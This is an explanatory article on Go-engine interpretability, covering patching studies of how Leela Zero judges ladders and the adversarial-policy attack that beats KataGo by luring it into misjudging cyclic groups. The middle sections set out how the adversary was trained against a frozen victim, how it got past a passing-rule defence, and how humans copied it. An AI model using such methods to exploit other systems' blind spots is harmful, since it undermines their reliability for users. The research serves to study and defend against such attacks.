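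Activation patching has a drawback. If a patch changes an early block, every later block receives a changed input, and the result doesn't show which of them passed the information on. Path patching separates these routes. It relies on the corrections that residual blocks add to the signal. With three blocks, the signal at the end is

x + F₀ + F₁ + F₂

where x is the signal that enters the first block and F₀, F₁ and F₂ are the corrections. F₁ depends on F₀, and F₂ depends on both. The information can pass through each block or go around it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths in total. To measure the direct effect of the first block, the researcher replaces F₀ in the final sum with its value from the breaker board, and keeps F₁ and F₂ as they were, although they would normally have changed too. To measure the path that runs from the first block through the third, the researcher replaces F₀ only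 in the input to the third block, recomputes F₂, and keeps everything else.

In Leela Zero there is a complication. After adding the correction, each block sets negative numbers to zero, so the final signal isn't a simple sum. Du got around this by redefining the correction as

F̃(x) = max(0, x + F(x)) − x

Adding F̃(x) to x gives exactly the same output as the original block, and the network becomes a sum of corrections again.

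### One channel in the first five blocks

Comparing a channel across several blocks makes sense only if the channel keeps its role. Du checked this by feeding the activations after each block directly into the policy head, which normally receives only the output of the last block. The policy head's output showed the outline of the position after just the first block. The best moves stood out by the tenth block, but the output did not closely resemble the final policy until after the 30th. Some channels held the positions of one player's stones through every block. Others changed their role partway, but most were stable for many blocks.

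For ladders, Du first patched each of the 256 channels across all the blocks. The effect was below 0.1% for 13 channels and between 0.1% and 1% for another 91. Du concluded that a major part of the network is not involved, but the other 152 channels each had an effect of 1% or more.

Du then used path patching to measure how much each block contributes to the ladder move. The first ten or so blocks have almost no direct effect on it. The direct effect generally grows towards the end of the network, although a few late blocks push in the opposite direction, perhaps to keep the policy from becoming overconfident. Du also measured the total effect of each pair of blocks, which includes everything that later blocks do with the result. By this measure, the first five blocks have a very large effect. They appear to compute features that the rest of the network uses to judge the ladder.

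Mapping the whole route would have been a huge task, because 40 blocks with 256 channels make 10,240 combinations of block and channel, and the largest circuit researchers had mapped at the time came from a network with 156 components. Du instead looked for a bottleneck in the early blocks and found one at channel 118. The table shows the main patches and the probability of the ladder move, calculated from the formula, for each. Du numbers the blocks from 0, so blocks 0–4 are the first five.

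| Activations taken from the breaker board | Effect | Probability of the ladder move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.7% |
| Channel 244 in blocks 0–4 | 15.7% | 27.0% |
| Channel 118 in blocks 0–4 | 79.9% | 5.6% |
| All | 100% | 3.4% |

Replacing channel 118 in the first five blocks changes 5 × 19 × 19 = 1,805 numbers, about one in 2,000 of the numbers the 40 blocks output. The network then treats a working ladder almost as if it were broken. Channel 244 has the next largest effect, about a fifth as large.

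The signal also appears about as early as it can. On one of Du's boards, information from the breaker needs at least four blocks to reach the ladder move, and channel 118 differs drastically between the two versions by block 4 (the fifth block, counting from zero). For the ladders in Du's data, the network picks up the distant stone in the early blocks, contrary to xela's guess that the first five or ten blocks of a Leela Zero network handle basic shapes and later ones take in more of the board.

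It can't work quite this quickly for every ladder. In the ladder from C3, the activations at C3 cannot depend on a breaker at Q13 until the sixth block. Channel 118 might register the breaker somewhere along the path, with later blocks carrying the signal to the start, or the network might handle such ladders differently. Du's boards don't show which happens, because their ladders are already under way and have only two starting lengths.

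How the network computes channel 118 is much less clear. Du traced its inputs back through the first four blocks and identified 154 combinations of block and channel that seemed important:

| Block | Important channels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41 |
| 1 | 58 |
| 2 | 37 |
| 3 | 18 |

Together these 154 components account for an effect of only 31.5%, which would lower the probability of the ladder move to about 18%. This effect is roughly 40% as large as that of replacing channel 118 itself. Most of the signal must therefore come from components outside this set, each contributing a little, or from combinations that the method missed. We know where the network records the breaker, but we don't yet know how it finds one.

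All these figures are for ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. To a human, the other three directions are the same problem on a rotated board, but a convolutional network's design doesn't carry over what it learns from one rotation to another, so Leela Zero has to learn each direction separately. Bashkansky and Hayman found a similar breaker signal for each of the other directions, also early in the network and with a large effect. The network performs about equally well in all four directions, so it seems to have had enough training data for each.

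Du found another sign of the same limitation in how the network handles passing. The network keeps information about the pass move in the top row of its internal grids, and the third row from the bottom also has some influence. Du therefore predicted that attractive moves in that third row would make the network more likely to pass. In a test with four rotations of the same position, the policy for ordinary moves was practically identical, but the probability of passing was two to three times as high in the orientation Du had predicted. This result doesn't involve ladders, but it shows that the network can process two positions differently even when they are identical to a Go player.

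### A breaker signal without a ladder

When Du moved one of the black stones so that the board no longer contained a ladder, Leela Zero's policy changed completely, but channel 118 looked nearly the same as before. This suggests that channel 118 is not a ladder detector, although pictures of its activations seem to show that it is.

The channel therefore carries some information about the possible breaker whether or not there is a ladder. Some other part of the network has to detect that a ladder has started, and later blocks have to combine the two pieces of information. Du's data could not reveal that other part, because every board in the 50 pairs contains a ladder. The measurement compares a ladder with a breaker to a ladder without one, so anything the network computes identically on both boards cancels out.

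This might also help explain xela's results. A 10-block network has enough room for an early signal like channel 118, but it may not have learned one, or its later blocks may not have learned to use it. Nobody has tested which explanation is right. Du suggested repeating the analysis on smaller networks and on earlier stages of training, which could show when the signal appeared.

Patching showed that some other channels were not causally relevant to the ladder judgement, although they looked like even stronger evidence that the network reads ahead. When Du plotted their activations, they seemed to show the ladder being played out across the board, much as a human would imagine the moves. From the patching result and the early appearance of the breaker signal, Du concluded that Leela Zero judges ladders with simple heuristics.

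Sometimes, however, a channel does what it appears to do. According to *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), Taufeeque and colleagues found "path channels" that extend a plan from both ends in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In chess, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) used activation patching to show that the network of Leela Chess Zero represents future moves and relies on them in some positions. In both cases the researchers had to intervene in the network, because they could not tell a plan from a by-product by looking at the activations alone.

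### Other studies of ladders in Go networks

The usual alternative to patching is a probe. A researcher freezes a trained network and trains a small second model to predict something, such as whether a ladder works, from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the activations contain the information, but the network might not use it. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) makes this point about Go concepts in general.

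A year before Du's study, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, probed ELF OpenGo and a weaker network trained to imitate human games for four patterns on the board: cuts, eyes, walls and ladders. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the four patterns averaged 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for ELF OpenGo. The best results generally came from early layers. Ladders scored by far the lowest of the four in both networks.

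This result gives Du only limited support, although information about ladders appears early in both studies. Tomlin and colleagues labelled a move as a ladder move if it extended a chain from its last liberty and left it with exactly two, regardless of any distant stones. A probe can therefore score well by recognising the start of a ladder, which is the part that channel 118 does not detect. In the researchers' experience, the imitation network also often played ladders badly, even though the probe could find these moves in its activations.

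*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* later tested more directly whether networks can judge a ladder's outcome. The researchers collected more than 1.6 million ladders from games between strong amateurs on the Tygem server, and the defender could escape in half of them. They had trained two ten-block networks on a million human games, one purely convolutional and the other with three transformer blocks among its ten. They froze both networks, added an output for the ladder's result, and trained only this new part. On a separate set of 166,500 ladders, the convolutional network reached 59.15% accuracy and the mixed one 80.01%.

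The scoring was strict, so the lower figure can't be compared directly with guessing between capture and escape. The new output ranges from −1 for a capture to 1 for an escape, and the researchers counted everything between −0.5 and 0.5 as wrong. A network whose outputs all fell in that range would have scored 0%. The lower figure shows that much of the information was missing from the convolutional network or was hard for the probe to extract, but it doesn't show how often the output was on the correct side of zero.

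This doesn't contradict Du's result, because a 40-block network trained by self-play could easily have a better ladder signal than a 10-block network trained on human games. It agrees quite well with the results from xela's 10-block network, which gave the ladder move 50% when the ladder worked and 47% when it was broken. But the ladders from real games are a harder test than Du's, because they have many other stones on the board and breakers of every kind. How well channel 118 would do on them is unknown.

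The same researchers also plotted attention maps, which show how strongly a transformer block connects a given point to every other point. In one position, three black stones can escape by running towards another black stone on the left of the board. The map for the first move of the escape highlights all four stones, and the researchers took this as a sign that the network had captured the idea of a ladder. They may well be right, but they did not test whether changing the attention would change the move. That test matters because Leela Zero's misleading channels also looked convincing until Du patched them.

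Since then, interpretability research on Go engines has mostly studied other questions. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) broke down the output of KataGo's value network into the effects of particular combinations of stones. It found that relatively few combinations mattered, but most of those involved many stones, which makes them hard to interpret. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models search for patterns that distinguish good positions from bad ones. They use these patterns to explain an engine's moves in words, but say they don't measure whether the explanations match the engine's internal reasoning. Neither study examines how a network judges ladders. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess network, cites Du's work for the test that fed early activations into the policy head, not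 for the ladder results.

No later study seems to have repeated Du's patching experiment on Leela Zero or any other Go network. Du's post proposed comparing Leela Zero with KataGo to see whether the two networks have similar mechanisms. For ladders, this comparison would have to account for KataGo's extra inputs. Removing the ladder marks from the input of a trained KataGo network would show how much it depends on them, but not how it would have learned to judge ladders without them.

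## Cyclic groups and the attack that exploits them

Wu could improve KataGo's ladder play because he knew what was wrong with it. The problem with cyclic groups was much less obvious. Professionals and amateurs had analysed games with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited its misjudgement of these groups until a program did in late 2022. The researchers had trained that program only to beat KataGo, and didn't know that Go engines had trouble with cyclic groups until afterwards.

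### A loop around another group

A cyclic group is a group that forms a large closed loop, usually round an enemy group. Someone who walks along it from stone to stone can go all the way round and return to the start without turning back. Most groups have ends and branches instead, like a tree. Of these three positions, only the first contains a cyclic group:

```
Cyclic group

. . . . . . . . .
. X X X X X X X .
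. X . . . . . X .
. X . O O O . X .
. X . . O . . X .
. X . . . . . X .
. X X X X X X X .
. . . . . . . . .

Ends cut apart

. . . . . . . . .
. . . O X X X X .
. X X X O . . X .
. X . . . . . X .
. X . O O O . X .
. X . . O . . X .
. X . . . . . X .
. X X X X X X X .
. . . . . . . . .

One stone missing

. . . . . . . . .
. X X X . X X X .
. X . . . . . X .
. X . O O O . X .
. X . . O . . X .
. X . . . . . X .
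. X X X X X X X .
. . . . . . . . .
```

In the position with the ends cut apart, Black also completely surrounds the four white stones, but the two ends of the black chain meet only diagonally, and White occupies both points that would join them. Those two white stones don't touch each other either, so White can't get out through the gap. In the position with one stone missing, Black can close the loop with one more move, but White can play there first to keep it open.

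The term "cyclic group" covers only loops large enough to contain another group, though there is no exact minimum size. The eight stones around a one-point eye also form a closed loop, but such small rings are common in ordinary games and don't count. The program that Wang and colleagues trained built its loops, and won, only on boards of at least 12×12.

The shape gives a group no special protection. In the diagram of the cyclic group, Black is in no danger, because the four white stones have eight liberties and Black can fill them. But if White also surrounds the loop from the outside, and the white stones inside can survive longer than the loop, Black has to make two eyes or break out. Otherwise White fills the liberties on both sides of the loop and captures all of it at once, which also rescues the white stones inside. A human judges such a position like any other capturing race. The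 networks tend to rate the loop as very safe regardless of its situation, possibly because they count the same liberties several times.

### Training against a frozen opponent

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained their program, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo, the victim, which could not adapt. The adversary trained only on positions where it was its own turn to move, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

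The researchers allowed themselves to run the victim's network on any position, but not to look at its weights. Anyone with a copy of an engine can do this. They used this access to change the adversary's search. When an ordinary engine looks ahead, it uses its own network to choose moves for both sides, which makes sense if the opponent plays in a similar way. The adversary's search uses its own network only for its own moves. On the victim's turns, it samples a move from the policy given by the victim's network.

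This matters a lot when a plan has a refutation that the victim is unlikely to play. Suppose one defensive move would ruin the adversary's trap, but the victim's policy gives it a probability of only 2%. An ordinary search would find the defence, concentrate on it and abandon the trap. In the adversary's search, only about one walk in 50 passes through the defence, so the trap still scores very highly.

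If the victim also searches, its policy alone predicts its moves imperfectly. Wang and colleagues tested a version that runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns, but this multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. They trained the adversary with the policy-only version, at 600 visits per move.

The adversary's network was small, with six residual blocks and 96 channels, compared with 40 blocks and 256 channels in the strongest KataGo network it faced. It started with random weights, so at first it lost practically every game. It could still learn from losses, because KataGo's method also trains the network to predict who will own each point at the end. But it needed some wins too, so the researchers used a curriculum of victims, starting with early networks from KataGo's published training history and switching to a stronger opponent each time the adversary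 won often enough.

Researchers had used similar attacks before, mainly on agents in simulated robotics. At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues trained a program that won 65% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero with 800 visits per move. Wang and colleagues could not establish whether AlphaZero is superhuman at that setting.

### The attack that made KataGo pass

The first adversary to succeed won in a different way. It took one corner and scattered stones around the rest of the board, where KataGo had far more influence. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Dead stones stay on the board under Tromp–Taylor rules, so an area that contains stones of both colours belongs to nobody. KataGo got no points for most of what it appeared to surround, and the adversary won with its corner.

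This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, KataGo predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, but it was one move away from losing by 86.

Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and given KataGo the win. Some people suspected that KataGo was following human customs, but Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its optional settings for human-style play and that it had trained under these rules. KataGo did make a real mistake, although the mistake depends on how a computer counts the score. A little search removed most of the problem, and with 32 visits per move the attack no longer worked.

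To block the attack, the researchers added a rule that KataGo may pass only when all its remaining legal moves are inside its own pass-alive territory, which it keeps even if it never plays there again. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against this defended version. The rule hardly affected KataGo's strength, and the defended version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both used 2,048 visits.

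The rule created a new weakness, because an engine that isn't allowed to pass may eventually have to play in a seki. In a seki, two groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses stones. Another of the researchers' adversaries learned to win by exploiting this. Results against the defended engine alone might therefore have reflected a weakness in the patch rather than in KataGo, so the researchers also tested their next adversary against the original engine.

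### Results against the defended engine

The second attempt used a curriculum of 28 stages. The first 11 used successively stronger KataGo networks without search, all with the passing rule. The remaining stages kept the strongest network and increased its search from 2 visits per move to 131,072. For a while nothing seemed to work, and the team considered cancelling the run before the adversary's win rate rose.

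The final adversary won nearly every game, with or without the passing rule:

| Victim | Visits per move | Adversary's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with the passing rule | 1 | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% |
| KataGo without the rule | 1 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |
| KataGo with the passing rule | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% |
| KataGo without the rule | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% |

The attack still won most of its games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. At 4,096 visits, it did slightly better against the original engine, which lacked the passing rule, so the rule was not the reason for its success. Simpler programs that played random moves, filled the edge of the board or mirrored the opponent had little success against the defended engine, even when it didn't search.

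Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 2,220 days on a single V100, a graphics processor widely used for AI at the time. This is 14% of the researchers' estimate for training KataGo. That estimate is a lower bound, so the true share may be smaller. The adversary needed only about a million training games, less than 2% as many as KataGo, but many of them took a lot of computation because the victim searched so deeply. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

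### A beginner that beats KataGo

The adversary is bad at Go. Wang and colleagues put it on the online server KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public and ranked around 17 kyu. Kyu grades run from about 30 for a complete beginner down to 1, with the stronger dan grades above them. A player at 17 kyu knows the basics but not much more. One of the paper's authors, a novice at Go, beat the adversary by 36.5 points with Black and by 65.5 with White.

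This result is incompatible with the usual way of rating players. The Elo system gives each player one number and predicts the result from the difference d between two players' numbers:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win rate of 97.3% corresponds to a difference of about 620 Elo points. If the Elo formula held for all opponents, the adversary would be that much stronger than KataGo with 4,096 visits, which is much stronger than any human, so the adversary should never lose to a novice. In fact, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, and novices beat the adversary. Game theorists call a relation like this non-transitive, and rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example.

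The researchers had looked from the start for an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to beginners. Someone with a more efficient training method might build a stronger engine than KataGo at a fraction of the cost, but its wins would not expose any particular weakness in KataGo. An adversary that loses to beginners can't be winning through general skill, so it must be exploiting something specific to KataGo.

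The 17 kyu ranking warrants some caution because, on KGS, the adversary's search still predicted its opponents' moves with KataGo's network, which is a poor model of a human amateur. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much, since the adversary also did badly against some of KataGo's own earlier networks.

KataGo still had this weakness after training on more than 50 million games against itself. Some researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, so that at a high level a stronger player beats a weaker one almost regardless of style. If that were always true, an engine that trained against itself for long enough would have few weaknesses left for a poor player to exploit.

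### One game from the first moves to the capture

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the paper's authors, analysed a typical win in detail. The adversary played White against KataGo, which played Black with 1,600 visits per move and the passing rule.

By move 9, White has played strange, inferior opening moves and Black is clearly better. KataGo, playing Black, estimates its chance of winning at more than 90%, and a strong human in its place would also be confident.

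At move 20, White starts to build a small group in the upper left, in a shape that players would normally consider dead. Elsewhere it plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and leaves the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects this helps later, because an engine that is already strong in an area can safely ignore several moves there.

At move 74, White begins to use its "dead" stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, it encloses the surrounding black stones from outside. Those black stones now form a closed loop around the white group.

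Up to move 189, Black can save the loop with straightforward moves and win by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks someone who has played for only a few months might find those moves. KataGo plays elsewhere at move 189, and from then on the loop cannot escape. The game continues for another 109 moves, but Black never has a chance to recover.

In the games that the adversary won, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often one move before the capture. In some games it first swung back and forth several times, for example during a ko fight. KataGo's predictions became about as accurate as in ordinary self-play only in the last 40 to 50 moves. The adversary's predictions were less confident and changed much more slowly.

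Pelrine also looked at ten games that the adversary lost. In every one, the adversary had built a loop or a loop with one stone missing, which KataGo seems to misjudge similarly. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the group immediately or on its next turn but didn't, partly because its search assumed that KataGo would play without looking ahead and leave the group undefended for another turn. KataGo defended it instead. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another group. It may have recognised the danger, but most of the moves would also have been natural for a player who was far ahead and trying to finish the game.

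### How the adversary arrived at loops

The adversary began using cyclic groups only partway through training. Pelrine examined sample games from the whole run of 545 million steps and found several quite different phases.

At first the adversary beat only the earliest KataGo network in the curriculum, and he couldn't identify a strategy in its wins. Without search, that network often misjudged liberties in all kinds of positions, so there were many ways to beat it.

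By about 220 million steps, the adversary regularly gave up most of the board and let KataGo build one enormous group with few liberties. Around this group it set up kos and left many single stones in atari. KataGo then often filled one of the group's last two liberties to keep two parts connected, and the adversary captured the whole group. Some of these groups were loops, but most were not. This worked against strong networks without search, but it almost never beat KataGo with 4,096 visits, because the engine could usually save the group as late as the move before the capture.

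Meanwhile the adversary began to lose more often to the early, weak network. When that network was ahead, it played many defensive moves, including unnecessary ones, and sometimes one of them happened to save the group. Pelrine doesn't think the network recognized the trap any better. Human beginners also play such moves when they can't tell whether a group is in danger. A stronger engine plays elsewhere if it evaluates the group as safe, so a wrong evaluation does more damage.

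From about 270 million steps, the adversary relied mostly on loops. It succeeded against KataGo with substantial search only after nearly 500 million steps, when it learned to set its trap several moves further in advance.

This history suggests that the adversary could find other weaknesses, but that the loop was the one that still worked against stronger opponents. A different training curriculum might have led to another weakness. The passing attack came first because the researchers trained that adversary only against engines without search.

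### Other engines, and people without a computer

Wang and colleagues also tested the same adversary against two engines it had never played. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000 rollouts. With so few wins, the difference between the two rates means little. Both rates are low, but a 17 kyu player would ordinarily have no chance against either engine.

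As on KGS, the adversary's search modelled the wrong opponent. Building the loop takes a hundred moves or more, and in that time an engine that plays slightly differently may disrupt it by chance. The low win rates therefore don't show that the other engines evaluate cyclic groups correctly.

Pelrine's own games are better evidence that they don't. He studied the adversary's game records, learned the strategy and used it without any help from a computer. His method had three steps:

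1. Build a small group and let the engine surround it.
2. Surround the engine's loop from outside.
3. Make sure of the capture before the engine notices the danger.

He also had to secure enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. In his game against KataGo with 100,000 visits per move, the inner group was ready by move 36. By move 95, KataGo's best move was to fill the last gap in the loop, so completing the loop was not itself a mistake. He had surrounded the loop by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. He also beat Leela Zero with 100,000 visits.

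On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest bot on the server at the time. He then gave it handicaps of three, five and nine stones and won every time. Wang and colleagues estimate that a professional given nine stones would win almost every game against any opponent, human or computer. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement still had many weak points at move 141, and the bot could easily have saved its group, but it never did.

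Other players have used the attack successfully against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, an engine from the Chinese company Tencent. On its website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, add that it is easy to teach novices to defend against it. Training engines to do so has been much harder. KataGo's developers began training it on cyclic positions in December 2022, but later adversaries found new versions of the attack that worked.

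In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, described the attack in a livestream. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), published on the Chinese site 凤凰网, reports that he said people could now beat the best engines by "playing dumb". He said researchers had set a very weak AI against a strong one, and humans then found they could copy it. They play messy moves, and the engine follows along and eventually loses, even with a nine-stone handicap. He called this a bug in the engine, not a win through real strength, and said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it then.

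The article doesn't mention cyclic groups, but the weak AI and the nine stones fit this attack closely. Pelrine's games followed a careful plan, even though the moves look like "playing dumb" to an opponent. Random bad moves would lose. Ke's claim about AlphaGo is plausible because its later versions learned in much the same way as Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, but nobody outside DeepMind can test it.

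### Is an engine with this weakness superhuman?

The human wins started an argument about whether these engines should still be called superhuman. Some people argued that if strong amateurs can consistently beat the best engines in legal games, without computer help during play, then the engines are not better than humans at Go. They thought it didn't matter that a computer discovered the method, since chess players often prepare openings with computers and still get credit for their wins.

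Others replied that this was a different kind of preparation. Humans had played against KataGo for years without finding the trick. Finding it took a specially trained program, about a million games, and a copy of the opponent that never learned from its defeats. Given a perfect simulation of a human champion and the same number of games, a program might well find a way to beat the champion too, but a real champion would notice the trick after a loss or two and stop falling for it.

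This is a good argument about how fair the contest is, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A program that studied a human champion would probably find weaknesses, but a beginner might not be able to exploit them. It seems unlikely that a champion could repeatedly lose an enormous group that a player with a few months' experience would save, though this is an intuition that nobody can test by experiment.

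There is little doubt about the engines' strength in ordinary games. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they attacked becomes superhuman at around 128 visits per move. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo received a two-stone handicap and still lost his first game against KataGo after a slight mistake at move 90, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). South Korea's national coach, commentating, said almost immediately that the game was practically lost. By contrast, Pelrine, a far weaker player than Shin, gave a version of KataGo nine stones and won, although the two engines were not identical and KataGo had trained on cyclic positions in the years between the games.

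Tseng and colleagues call an engine "human robust" if no opponent can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid. The KataGo of 2022 was clearly superhuman in ordinary play but not human robust. It seems reasonable to call such an engine "superhuman", as Wang and colleagues do, as long as nobody takes the word to mean unbeatable. The common claim that AI has "solved" Go is harder to defend. In game theory, a game is solved when the result of perfect play is known, and no one knows that for Go on a full-sized board.

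## Why networks think a cyclic group is safe

KataGo can judge a group correctly when its stones form an open ring, but mistakenly rate almost the same group as safe when the ring closes and the group becomes cyclic. David Wu's explanation is that the network adds up a group's liberties along its connected stones, so it counts the same liberties repeatedly when the stones form a loop. Tests with edited boards show fairly convincingly that the loop itself causes the mistake. Wu's explanation is much less certain, because nobody has found such a count inside a network.

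### Counting from neighbour to neighbour

A 3×3 convolution carries information only one point in each direction, so the network needs many layers to count a long chain's liberties. Wu compares this to the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message from one to the next. Each layer has its own weights, so the network has to learn each step separately.

KataGo's global pooling doesn't solve the problem because a board-wide average mixes the liberties of all the groups, and each group needs its own count.

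The network could get that count by passing numbers along the stones. For example, a stone in the middle of an east-west chain receives 3 from its eastern neighbour if there are three liberties on that side. The stone itself touches one empty point, so it passes 4 to its western neighbour. If it receives 1 from the west, it passes 2 to the east. The total at this stone is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

In general, let l(i) be the number of empty points next to stone i. The message from i to a neighbouring stone j is

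m(i→j) = l(i) + Σ m(k→i)

where the sum covers all of i's other neighbours in the chain, but not j. Leaving out j prevents a number from going straight back to where it came from. The total at stone i is

C(i) = l(i) + Σ m(k→i)

and this time the sum covers all the neighbours.

On a chain that branches like a tree, this rule gives the correct total at every stone, because each branch has an end and its liberties arrive only once. (An empty point that touches two stones of the chain would count twice, but those stones are close together, so a layer or two could correct for it.) A loop has no end, so a number passed west from a stone eventually returns from the east with that stone's own liberties already included, and the rule adds them again.

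Wu, posting as lightvector, also described the idea more loosely in the Life in 19x19 thread *Ars Technica article about go*. In that version, the network in effect starts anywhere on the group and adds up eyes and liberties in every direction until it reaches each end. If the total comes to two eyes, or more liberties than the neighbouring groups have, the network treats the group as alive.

### A ring of 16 stones

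The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured from any network. Sixteen black stones form the outline of a 5×5 square, with two liberties, each next to a different stone. All messages start at zero, and each convolution moves them one stone further around the ring. KataGo's 40 residual blocks contain 80 such convolutions, so the messages can go around the ring five times.

Now take a stone on the ring with no liberty of its own. Every lap adds both liberties to the number that arrives clockwise, and both again to the number that arrives anticlockwise. After 80 steps the total is

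2 directions × 5 laps × 2 liberties = 20

Suppose instead that the same 16 stones lie in an open line and still share two liberties. The message from the far end arrives within 15 steps, and after that the total stays the same.

| Convolutions | Laps of the ring | Count on the ring | Count on the open line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 32 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 48 | 3 | 12 | 2 |
| 64 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
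| 80 | 5 | 20 | 2 |

A chain with two liberties usually loses a capturing race against a chain with five, but a chain with 20 would easily win. The network can misjudge the race without using all 80 convolutions, because a single lap around the cycle already doubles the number of liberties it counts.

For a ring of n stones with L liberties, the average count after t steps is roughly 2tL/n, so the error shrinks as the loop gets longer. In 80 steps, a signal can travel only twice around a loop of 40 stones, and the network would count two liberties as eight. If the mechanism were this simple, very long loops should fool the network less than shorter ones. No published test seems to have compared loops of different lengths.

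Counting eyes twice would be even worse, because a loop with a single eye would appear to have two and therefore to be permanently alive.

### Why training doesn't correct the count

The small loops around one-point eyes shouldn't cause this problem. A few layers can cover the whole shape, and the network has to recognise eyes anyway to determine whether a group has two.

Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of games contain a large loop that isn't already safe for some other reason, so the simple counting rule works in almost every game. In top-level professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news.

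Even on a large loop, the rule often gives the right answer by luck, because the group is alive anyway. One example is the two-headed dragon, in which two black chains form a loop. The only gaps between them are two empty points, each touching both chains. Either point on its own would be a false eye. But each chain has both points as liberties, so White can't play on either point until the other is filled, and the group lives.

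A better rule would have to recognise when a message has returned to a stone it has already visited. That is harder to learn and takes up capacity the network could use elsewhere. Even at one game in 1,000, KataGo's 50 million self-play games would have contained up to 50,000 such loops. But training reduces the average error over all positions, so a rule that helps only with these games has to compete with improvements that help with the rest.

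Wu's figure of 0.1% is an impression, not a count, but KataGo's self-play games are public, so somebody could check it. KataGo's judgement of loops changed a lot within two months after Wu began adding them to a few tenths of a percent of the training games, which gives the figure some indirect support. If loops had already been that common, adding them should have made less difference. Wu was more than 70% confident that this combination of convolutions and scarce data is the main reason for the weakness, even if the details turn out to be wrong.

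### Boards that differ only in the loop

A loop that the adversary is about to capture has other features that might cause a network to misjudge it. It is large, it surrounds an enemy group that looks dead, and it often shares liberties with that group. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, an Online Go Server forum thread, one player suggested that KataGo automatically treats the enclosed stones as dead, although they have enough liberties to outlast the group around them.

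Wu's edited boards are good evidence against this. He took positions that KataGo misjudged and cut the loop with a crosscut, much like the one in the earlier diagram with the ends cut apart, but kept the inner group surrounded. KataGo then judged the positions correctly. Wu compared a closed loop with two arrangements in which the surrounding stones didn't link back to themselves, and KataGo misjudged only the closed loop. It made no difference whether most of the liberties were outside the ring or between the ring and the inner group. He reported that this pattern was consistent across many positions but gave no error rates.

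Wang and colleagues did a more controlled version of the same test with four pairs of boards:

| Source of the position | Difference between the two boards | State of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | Two neighbouring stones swap colours | Closed or cut; the group is dead |
| A researcher's game against KataGo | One stone changes colour | Closed or cut; the group is dead |
| The adversary's game against KataGo | One stone moves by one point | Closed, or open but still possible to close; the group is alive |
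| The same game | The latest move is on a different point | Already broken on both boards |

In the pair built by hand, the change does not affect the score, the number of liberties, which groups live, or the best next moves. In the pair from the researcher's game, it shifts the score by one point at most, too little to change the winner. A human would judge the two boards in each pair the same way, but many versions of KataGo's network, playing without search, evaluated the closed loop and the cut loop very differently.

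These tests rule out explanations based on the group's size, its actual liberties, or the mere presence of enclosed stones. They don't show that repeated counting is the cause, because any faulty rule that depends on a closed loop would produce the same result. For example, the network might have learned that a connected group owns whatever it encloses. That rule holds in most games, but it would make a doomed loop look safe until somebody cut it.

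Wu also tested other engines by hand, looking directly at each network's policy and value in chosen positions. A couple of years before the attack, he had found that ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero had a lot of trouble with cyclic groups, and he later found the same in MiniGo, another independent reproduction of AlphaZero. According to a comment under *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a blog post about the attack, all neural Go engines of the time badly misjudged the same final positions and differed mainly in the moves they happened to choose on the way there.

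This is better evidence of a shared weakness than the adversary's few wins against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, because the engine can't avoid the loop by accident. But all these engines combined a convolutional network with self-play, so the tests don't show which of the two causes the weakness.

### Differences inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked at where inside KataGo the closed loop makes a difference. They compared nine versions of the 40-block network, saved at roughly equal intervals during training. The adversary had learned to beat the middle version. Only the last two versions had trained on positions with cyclic groups, and both were better at judging some of those positions. If adversarial training changes how the network handles loops, these two should differ from the middle version more than the others do.

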